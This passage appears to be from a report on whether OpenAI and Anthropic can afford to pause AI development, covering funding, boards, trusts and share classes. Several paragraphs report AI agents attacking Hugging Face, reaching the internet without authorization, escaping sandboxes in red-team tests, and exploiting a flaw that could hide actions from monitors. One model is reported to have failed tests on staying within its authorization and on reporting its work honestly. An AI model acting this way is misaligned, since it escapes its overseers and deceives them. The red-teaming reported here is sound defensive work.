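| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | To strengthen monitoring and isolation | Resumed after two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | To gather more evidence that models would behave as intended | Restarted on 28 August |
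| 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access | Resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results in safety tests | Release cancelled |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the summer halts as the company's decisions. Neither mentions the Safety and Security Committee. The Preparedness Framework required the company to slow work on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and OpenAI informed the White House voluntarily. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* describes the September training pause as a company decision too. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI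 resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the release was cancelled because GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in staying within its authorization and in telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or his designate.

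The two delays that Kolter described must have come before the halts, since he testified in May. The committee may have influenced the halts in private, and OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the attack, but there is no public evidence that it ordered any of the halts. Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues. The attack is good evidence of poor monitoring but much weaker evidence that directors put profit first, because careless managers with no thought of money could have made the same mistakes.

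In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for cancelling the release but argues that a private company should not have the power to make such a decision. His objection would apply even if OpenAI always chose well. The managers who were free to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra could also have released it, unless the committee had stepped in, and outsiders might never have seen the test results that worried the managers.

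### Could OpenAI stop because it had the money?

OpenAI had plenty of money when the halts began. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). By the end of March the total had reached $122 billion, and investors valued the company at $852 billion. OpenAI described the money as committed capital, according to Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu*, so it may not have received all of it at once.

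OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At that rate, the $122 billion raised in March would cover about 11 quarters of losses. Two weeks of losses come to about $1.7 billion, or 1.4% of the round, and six months to almost $22 billion, or 18%. This rough calculation is generous to OpenAI because operating losses leave out much of the spending on building data centres, and because customers may switch to rivals during a six-month pause. But it suggests that OpenAI could easily afford a two-week pause.

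OpenAI wrote that the halts also brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is a tiny fraction of what OpenAI had raised.

Private investors can be impatient. Amazon and Nvidia, which sell cloud computing and chips to AI developers, accounted for $80 billion of the $110 billion committed to OpenAI in February. A long pause in training could reduce their sales as well as the value of their OpenAI shares. There is no evidence that either company pressed OpenAI to resume training.

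OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, having postponed its stock market listing. In Weiss's model, an investor could insist on a release at this point because the company needs the next payment. OpenAI held the model back anyway, and announced the decision a day before its annual developers' conference, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Because it had the March money, OpenAI probably did not need new funds badly enough for an investor to force a release.

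The decision also cost OpenAI less than it appears, because customers had other new products to buy. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and it said that others would follow soon. It gave up one improved version of a model that was already on sale.

### Or did the incidents force it to stop?

OpenAI's behavior before the attack suggests that money alone was not enough to make it pause. It already had the March funding in June, when its staff advised that they did not need to stop the suspicious test, and in July, when it restarted testing three days after the server crash. It stopped much more work once another company had suffered an attack and gone public about it. The September training pause also followed an incident. Money made these pauses affordable, but the incidents explain their timing much better.

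OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune reported. This is plausible for Astra, since OpenAI said the model had no part in the attack and slowed its development because of its own test results. GPT-6.1 Astra also failed tests before it reached customers. These two decisions are the best evidence that OpenAI would stop without an incident involving the model in question. But it made both in the months after the attack, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing, so we can't infer from them what it would have done without a recent attack.

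The incidents would also not necessarily have forced every company to stop. OpenAI described the August slowdown as its own choice, and President Trump was dismissing calls for stronger guardrails, so the federal government was not pushing hard for a pause. A company with little money left might have patched the obvious flaws and carried on, as OpenAI did in early July. Most likely, the incidents gave OpenAI a reason to stop and its funding let it do so without much hardship. Since each known pause in training lasted a few weeks at most, the events of 2026 are weak evidence of what OpenAI or its investors would do if safety required a six-month halt.

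### What investors did next

OpenAI had received the first $11 billion of its new round by 6 November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. By 12 November the total had reached $15 billion. By then the company had cut its target from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion. The valuation was 11% below the $1.4 trillion OpenAI had wanted, but 47% above its March valuation.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes OpenAI's lower valuation to a fall in AI companies' share prices, worries about their infrastructure spending, and possible new obstacles to data centres after the US midterm elections. The drop is also roughly what we would expect if the halts had frightened investors. Investors were also discussing a lower valuation for Anthropic's listing, $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion, a drop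 of 13% to 20%. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) gives higher figures but also shows both valuations falling, OpenAI's from $1.5 trillion to $1.25 trillion and Anthropic's from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

| Source of the figures | Fall in OpenAI's valuation | Fall in Anthropic's expected valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Hindustan Times | 11% | 13–20% |
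| *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* | 17% | 25% |

OpenAI's valuation fell less than Anthropic's, which suggests that OpenAI's halts were not the main cause of the decline. The comparison is crude because OpenAI's starting figure was a price it hoped to get, Anthropic's was a guess about a future listing, and Anthropic had safety incidents of its own. Still, investors are unlikely to have punished OpenAI heavily for the halts. Some may have found them reassuring, though no participating investor has said so publicly.

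Before OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. On 22 October, the AI safety research organizations METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses that they had found in a trial review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

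OpenAI now expects to list its shares in 2027, according to Interfax-Ukraine. A listing would not cancel the California agreement, which ends only if both parties consent in writing. The committee's approval right is less secure because it depends on a contract that the Foundation and the company can change without California's consent. They must still promptly send the attorney general any material amendment. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over the board and the committee's rights will survive the listing.

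## Anthropic: a trust, a founders' share and public shareholders

Seven former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. No charity has ever controlled it. In 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees would gradually gain the power to choose most of the directors. For its Nasdaq listing in November 2026, it added the Founder LLC, which outvotes all other shareholders on general matters. Together, the trust and the Founder LLC elect every director, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

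### What each share votes on and earns

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and the public can buy only Class A. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes who holds the others.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Claim to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share on general matters, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
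| F | The Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of directors the trust does not choose | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Election and removal of a majority of directors | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, plus Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
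| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | None |

Amazon and Google therefore own part of Anthropic but cannot vote their Class N shares. If Amazon sold some of these shares to an unrelated buyer, they would become Class A shares, which the buyer could vote. Amazon's own influence comes from the computing it supplies.

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. The holdings that Financial Express lists, which include some stock options, add up to 1.70 billion shares, about twice the 846.8 million in the Public Benefit Fund. Lichtenberg puts the fund's shares at about 5% of the company, so the founders own roughly 10%. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports an offer price of $83, which valued the founders' shares at about $141 billion.

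The founders can also vote their Class A shares. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that a founder may vote them differently from the Class F share. If the founders hold a tenth of the Class A shares, those add about 5 percentage points to the 50.1%. Seven founders who agreed would then cast around 55% of general votes. The true figure may be slightly higher because Class N shares do not count in these votes.

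The gap between the founders' votes and their ownership will probably widen. Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company in total, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the vote. Issuing new shares does not dilute that vote, and a founder could give away 98% of their own shares without losing their say over the Class F share.

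If a delayed release took $10 billion off Anthropic's value, the founders would lose about $1 billion between them today, and about $200 million once they had honored their pledges. Honoring the pledges would therefore give them less financial reason to hurry a release. It would also mean they lost less of their own money if a reckless release ruined the company, though they might still care about the charities that held the donated shares.

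Anthropic told investors that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. It also warned that the arrangement could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests, even in the long term. It wrote that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

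### How seven founders cast one vote

The seven founders jointly control the Class F share through the Founder LLC, where each has one vote. A majority normally decides, although some decisions need a higher threshold. Dario and Daniela Amodei have two of the seven votes, so they need two more founders to agree with them for a majority.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. Suppose shareholders propose that an outside auditor check every new model. Three founders support the proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while 70% of the Class A votes are in favor. Then 70% of the Class F votes also count in favor, and the proposal passes.

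This is a real form of accountability, but outsiders cannot bring it about. The seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI and may well continue to. As long as four of them agree, the public's votes cannot change the result.

### The trust and its four seats

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company designed the trust so that its trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust gained the right to elect more directors in stages, as time passed and the company raised money, and was to be able to elect a majority of the board within four years. The company also created a board seat for its newer investors.

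In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust now made up a majority. That majority ended when another director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

That left six directors on a board of seven. The trust had chosen Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three were the Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected. For about five months, therefore, the trust did not have the majority it was entitled to. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could decide an evenly split vote.

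Reports also differ on whether the trust can freely choose four of the seven directors. It has the right to elect four, but the charter sets additional approval requirements for one of those seats, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). thezvi likewise calls one of the seats "trickier". The trust can therefore fill only three seats, one short of a majority, without anyone else's approval. The Founder LLC's votes normally decide the three seats that the trust does not elect.

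The fourth seat matters most when the trust and the founders disagree. If the seat stays empty for lack of the extra approval, the board could split three to three. The chief executive would then decide, if the old tie-breaking rule survived the listing.

It also matters who gives the approval. If the board's nominating committee gave it, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, would have a say in who gives the trust its majority. She sits on that committee, as Nasdaq's rules allow because Anthropic is a controlled company and doesn't need an independent one. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* attributes the controlled status to the trust's power over the board. The trust is meant to be independent, but its power over the board thus allows Anthropic to give its president a role in choosing directors.

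### Who can overrule the trust

Shareholders cannot eliminate the trust's share by vote alone. Under the charter in force before the listing, converting Class T into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the trust's lawyers, describes how a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement even if the trustees objected. Critics thought this might make the trust worthless. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

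The listing has made the founders more important to any attempt to overrule the trust. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can overrule it together. The employees vote through Class E, almost entirely in proportion to the number of shares each has pledged to charity.

If the founders need the employees' support, Class E is a check on them too. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's had to threaten to resign to influence their board in 2023. The vote is weighted towards employees who have promised to give their gains away. Those employees may care less about their own wealth, but they could still want the share price to rise for the sake of the charities they support. Employees also work for the founders, so many may share the founders' views or hesitate to vote against them.

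An outside shareholder will find it hard to enforce the trust agreement in court. The agreement requires an investor or group to hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing, and to keep that stake until the case ends. The calculation excludes the Class F share and any shares trustees own. A 10% holding would have cost on the order of $100 billion at the offer price, and an investor who first bought at the listing could not sue before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the Founder LLC have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

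Sharma names no public official among those who may enforce the trust agreement. By contrast, California's attorney general can go to court over OpenAI's safety commitments. Anthropic shareholders may have other legal remedies, including suits over the duties of a public benefit corporation, but those would not enforce the trust agreement.

In early October, loops complained that outsiders could not read the agreement. Anthropic filed it with the prospectus on 26 October, so outsiders can now check the rules for changing the trust, even if few of them could sue over a breach.

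### When the founders' share expires

A process to end the founders' special voting rights starts if fewer than three eligible founders remain in the Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days. According to Libnanews, after another 450 days, or about a year and a half in total, Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Closing the Founder LLC could also end the arrangement.

Class E expires along with Class F, while the trust keeps its share and its right to elect a majority of the directors. Class A shareholders would then decide general matters and elect the remaining directors. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

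Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so only about a third of the directors will face election in any one year. Companies once used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, and Anthropic has long worried about powerful AI falling into the wrong hands. But it would also slow public shareholders who wanted to replace directors after a reckless release.

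The founders may keep control through the period when Anthropic makes its most dangerous decisions. Up to four of the seven founders could leave without starting the countdown. thezvi expects the Class F share to last beyond the point when Anthropic forecasts that AI far more capable than people will arrive.

### A disputed release, step by step

Suppose a new Anthropic model proves unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The safety staff want three more months of testing. The sales staff have promised the model to customers this month, and a rival is about to release a similar one.

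Before each release, Anthropic's in-house Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous capabilities, makes the first assessment of how the model could help attackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use.

Commentators disagree on whether the prospectus makes clear who takes this decision. Stokel-Walker found no account as clear as OpenAI's. Sharma's article carries the summary "Anthropic’s filing shows who can pause a release", but it takes the names of the decision-makers from a separate document, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plan for development or release can go ahead. Stokel-Walker is therefore right that the process described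 in the prospectus leaves the decision-maker unclear, but the policy settles who normally decides.

The chief executive will know what a delay costs. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and an accompanying private sale, but had computing commitments of $895.4 billion. Sharma suggests that a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay before it approves a launch, so that the directors know whether the company could afford one.

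If Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer want to go ahead, the safety staff can hope that the board's safety and risk committee will object. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the committee's members were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. The committee helps oversee the safety and security of models, a weaker role than that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Anthropic's committee could still raise its concerns with the full board.

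The board can overrule the chief executive or dismiss him. With seven directors, blocking the release would take four votes, either from all four directors in the trust's seats or with support from at least one of the other three. With one of the trust's seats empty, as in October, the three directors chosen by the trust could not outvote the other three.

The trust cannot order Anthropic to wait. Anthropic told investors that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", but Popular AI reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves either. They can advise the board and replace directors, and the new directors can then act against him.

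Suppose one of the trust's three sitting directors sides with management, so that the board favors the release by four votes to two. The trust could remove that director and appoint two others who want a delay. The board would then oppose the release by four votes to three. But if the trust could not get the extra approval for one of those appointments, the vote would be tied at three to three, and management could win if the chief executive still had the deciding vote.

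The trustees need time to learn of the dispute, agree among themselves and find new directors, and must then wait for the board to meet. By then Anthropic may have released the model. The new board could withdraw it, but hackers might have used it in the meantime. The power to remove directors is more useful before a release, if directors fear removal, or after one, to prevent the same mistake from happening again.

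The trustees have a more direct say when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little risk because other companies' models are already dangerous. The policy then requires both the board and the trust to explicitly approve the report on the model's risks. In our example, Amodei might well make that argument by pointing to the rival's model, and the trustees could then refuse their approval before the release.

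This safeguard depends on somebody recognizing when the rule applies. Management could argue that its case for release rests mainly on the model's own safeguards and mentions the rival only in passing. Sharma asks who ensures that Anthropic gets the approvals before proceeding, and how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement. Without clear answers, the people who want the release may also decide whether they need the trust's permission.

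### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. A revision in October 2024 gave more precise definitions of dangerous capabilities, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and specified stronger safeguards for models that had them.

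Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the promise conditional. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. If a rival is level with Anthropic and Anthropic's safeguards are not ready, the 2026 version allows Anthropic to continue, whereas the first policy required it to stop. Anthropic must still assess the risks and may decide to wait.

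*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of a post about Anthropic's ethics, relays critics' argument that fundraising and competition influence the company's decisions more than its formal safety commitments do. The post also reports finding no clear account of how Anthropic would ever decide to stop building more powerful models.

The timing gives this view some support. According to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion in September and $350 billion in November. Its valuation therefore rose almost sixfold in the year before it weakened its promise. When it confidentially filed for its listing in mid-2026, it was worth just under $1 trillion, as The Decoder reported in *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*.

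But not all of the commitments weakened as the valuation rose. The trust must approve certain risk reports, which gives outsiders a say before a release. In September 2026, with the listing two months away, Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and it was prepared to do so without waiting for its rivals.

Anthropic's own explanation is that pausing alone does little good if less careful rivals carry on. The 2026 policy fits this explanation quite well, because Anthropic kept the promise to pause for cases in which it has a large lead, when rivals would have less chance of overtaking it during a pause.

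However, competitive and financial motives are hard to separate. Investors pay more for Anthropic's shares because they expect it to remain a leading developer, and a long pause would threaten that position. An executive who feared that a careless rival would take the lead would therefore often make the same choice as one who feared a lower share price.

The evidence suggests that Anthropic gave up a demanding promise and added easier ones, since admitting evaluators is far less burdensome than stopping work for six months. This is consistent with growing commercial pressure, but we cannot conclude from a single major retreat that the rising valuation caused it. We would learn more from a case in which Anthropic had a clear lead and a worrying model, because the policy would then favor a pause and concern about rivals would be a much weaker excuse for avoiding one.

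### How independent are the trustees?

The best argument for the trust is that its trustees have no money at stake in the decision. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, they would lose nothing if a delay lowered the company's value. They also don't sit on the company's board, whereas most of the Foundation's directors sit on OpenAI's.

Financial independence does not guarantee independence from the founders, who helped to choose the first trustees. The trustees have since chosen their own successors. They serve one-year terms so that their colleagues can reconsider them often, but like-minded trustees could keep reappointing one another. No investor or public authority elects them, so Fried and Reiter's phrase "agents without principals" fits them fairly well.

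Few of the trustees specialize in AI safety. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Anthropic recruited Richard Fontaine for his national security experience. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined in June 2026. The Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. That left one of the five seats empty. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was among the first trustees but left in 2024.

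thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. This may be less of a weakness than it seems. Tallarita thought the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman may have had too many AI experts, and people who have managed financial crises or advised governments may be better at resisting pressure. Narasimhan, whom the trustees chose as a director, has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. But trustees who cannot judge a technical argument for themselves will depend on somebody who can. If they rely on Anthropic's managers, they will have the same trouble that OpenAI's directors had with Altman.

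A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that the trust may exist to free Anthropic's leaders from shareholders rather than to constrain them. The founders' share makes this suggestion more persuasive, because it protects the founders both from investors who want a release this quarter and from investors who are angry about a disaster. With that share in place, only the trust can remove a majority of the directors against the founders' wishes, and so far it has been slow even to fill an empty seat.

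The trustees still have some power even though others can override them. To overrule them, the founders would have to win over their employees and defend the decision in public, perhaps while journalists were asking why the trustees wanted a delay. Some employees joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and might refuse to support the founders. The trustees would be in a stronger position than OpenAI's directors were in November 2023 if they explained their reasons early and had test results to support them. But if most of the staff sided with the founders, the trustees could lose both the dispute and their power over the board.

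## Listing or waiting: what a pause costs a public company

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026. In an interview Fortune released on 12 September, Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year. Amodei called for slower AI development the same day, but he took Anthropic public about ten weeks later.

### Why OpenAI waited

Sam Altman said that "everything happening with safety" made this "an ill-advised moment to go public", according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). He added that OpenAI felt no pressure to list. He said there was a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how companies and governments could work together, and that he was happy to do it "as a private company", according to *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked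 Hugging Face two months earlier. That same week, researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, writing that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

A listing could have made some of this work more awkward. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra about two weeks after the interview. Investors revalue a private company only when it next sells shares, but employees of a listed company would have seen the effect on their savings the next morning.

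OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. In the third quarter it lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost about three cents, although the two companies measure their losses somewhat differently. High interest rates make shares in a loss-making company harder to sell, because they reduce the present value of profits it expects far in the future. A profit of $100 expected in ten years is worth about $61 today at 5% interest, but about $46 at 8%. Stock markets were weak too. By November, investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off quickly enough, and many companies had moved their IPOs to 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026).

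The market explanation fits the dates poorly, since The Korea Times places most of the trouble in the month before Anthropic's debut, well after Altman's interview. Anthropic also listed in the same bad market. OpenAI's losses are a better explanation, because Altman knew about them in September and they would have been hard to defend to new shareholders. The attack on Hugging Face may itself have been a commercial reason to wait, since buyers would probably have paid less for shares in a company that had just lost control of its agents.

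OpenAI gave up little by waiting to list, because private investors were still willing to value it at more than $1 trillion. The delay is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would sacrifice much money for safety, though safety may well have been one of Altman's real reasons.

Amodei seemed relaxed about the timing of Anthropic's listing. On the Friday before the listing, he told Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, "we're not super fussed on when exactly", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*. His call for a slower pace applied to the whole industry, so it did not rule out a listing.

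Anthropic also made its models less restrictive in the weeks before it filed its prospectus. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the updated models intervened 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users could expect about 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity. OpenAI, meanwhile, was warning customers that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. This contrast is consistent with the idea that the coming listing made Anthropic keener to please customers. But customers had complained that its earlier models refused harmless requests, and blocking fewer harmless requests does not necessarily let more dangerous ones through.

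### The sale and the first two days of trading

Anthropic had expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many as were available, and it raised the price to $83. It also increased the offering from 825 million to 980 million shares, according to The Tech Portal. The banks managing the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million. This brought the proceeds to $93.5 billion before fees, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026).

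| Sale | Shares | Money raised | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares sold to the public | 1.103 billion | $91.6 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shares sold to the public | 23.65 million | $2.0 billion | The co-founders |
| Private placement | 313.25 million | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |

A private placement is a sale of shares to chosen buyers outside the public offering. The buyers here were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. Like Amazon, they hold Class N shares, which carry no votes. They also belong to the industry that supplies Anthropic with chips and computing, so most of them have reason to want it to keep growing, both as shareholders and as suppliers.

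Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17* reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on Thursday 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. On Friday they traded at around $87 to $89. Safety news does not seem to have caused the fall. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) noted that US share indexes had reached seven-month lows on the day of the debut, and on Friday the chipmakers AMD and Marvell each fell by more than 8%. A portfolio manager told The Korea Times that investors were sceptical of the market and did not think anything was inherently wrong with Anthropic.

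The first two days are therefore no evidence of how shareholders would react to a pause. The pricing of the shares is slightly more informative. More than three weeks before the sale, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new model for over a month, and investors still paid more than the top of the price range. A pause of that length evidently did not deter them. But they knew that revenue was growing very quickly, and they might have reacted differently to an open-ended pause.

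Slower growth probably worries investors more. Traders on prediction markets lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value by about 4% when they learned that its revenue had grown by "only" 45% in three months, according to thezvi, who thinks the drop would have been larger if they had not already expected bad news. At Friday's price, investors were paying about $40 for each dollar of the past year's sales. That price makes sense only if they expect sales to grow for years, so a long pause could do far more damage to the share price than to one year's revenue.

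### What a year of lower revenue would cost

Anthropic published its third-quarter results in an amended prospectus on 2 November. Revenue was $16.96 billion and the operating loss was $0.57 billion, so operating costs were $17.52 billion. Over four such quarters, revenue would be $67.8 billion and operating costs would be $70.1 billion.

Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The listing and the private placement added $117.6 billion before fees, bringing the total to about $249.5 billion.

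Suppose Anthropic releases no new models for a year, and revenue runs 30% below the third-quarter pace as some customers move to rivals. Revenue for the year would be $47.5 billion. If costs did not change, the company would lose $22.6 billion, or about 9% of its cash. A three-month pause with the same drop in revenue would reduce sales by $5.1 billion, or about 2% of the cash, which Anthropic could easily afford.

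The 30% is an assumption, and customers could leave faster. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. If revenue fell by 60%, the year's loss would be about $43 billion, or 17% of the cash.

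The estimate may also be too high, because some costs would fall with revenue, such as the share Anthropic pays cloud companies for reselling its models. Rijo reported that about $2.0 billion of the third-quarter costs were non-cash charges for a donation-matching program.

A pause in training might raise revenue at first. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing than it could supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), less than a third of the company's spending on computing in the first half of the year went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic stopped training a model, it could use some of the idle chips to serve more customers. Its revenue would suffer later, when rivals had released better models and it had nothing new to offer.

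### Contracts that depend on growth

This estimate keeps costs at their third-quarter level, but Anthropic has already agreed to spend much more. It has $895.4 billion in computing commitments, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September.

The $70.1 billion of annual costs already includes computing, so we cannot simply add the $69.8 billion to it. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of $39.4 billion. If the contracts cover everything it now uses, the extra cost in the coming year is $30.4 billion, the difference between $69.8 billion and $39.4 billion.

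| One year, in billions of dollars | Revenue | Costs | Loss | Share of cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter pace continues | 67.8 | 70.1 | 2.3 | 1% |
| Revenue 30% lower, costs unchanged | 47.5 | 70.1 | 22.6 | 9% |
| Revenue 30% lower, contracted computing added | 47.5 | 100.5 | 53.0 | 21% |

The extra could be as much as $50 billion if Anthropic also renewed all the short-term capacity it rented in the third quarter and none of that capacity was part of the $69.8 billion. A company that had paused would have little reason to renew it.

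Anthropic owes the $30.4 billion whether it pauses or not, so the sum is not a cost of pausing. The company expects to pay it out of revenue growth. Revenue rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, and one more rise of that size would almost cover the higher costs in the last row of the table. A pause of a few weeks might delay that growth slightly, but during a year-long pause the bills would keep rising while revenue stood still or fell.

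The gap would become much harder to cover in later years. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers had delivered everything. If other costs stayed at $30.7 billion, Anthropic would need about $134 billion a year in revenue to break even, twice its third-quarter pace. With revenue held at $47.5 billion, it would lose about $86 billion a year. At that rate, the cash left after the first year of the pause would last a little over two more years.

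The money would probably last somewhat longer than that, because the suppliers will deliver the capacity gradually and a company in trouble would cut other spending. Anthropic also had $14.8 billion of unused credit. But according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026), Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount, which is not included in the $895.4 billion.

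Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". It said it needs this growth to generate the cash for its commitments. It also told investors that it expects its growth to slow.

### Which contracts Anthropic can cancel

Anthropic owes at least $276.2 billion to three cloud companies even if it does not use the capacity. This is about 31% of all its commitments.

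| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum |
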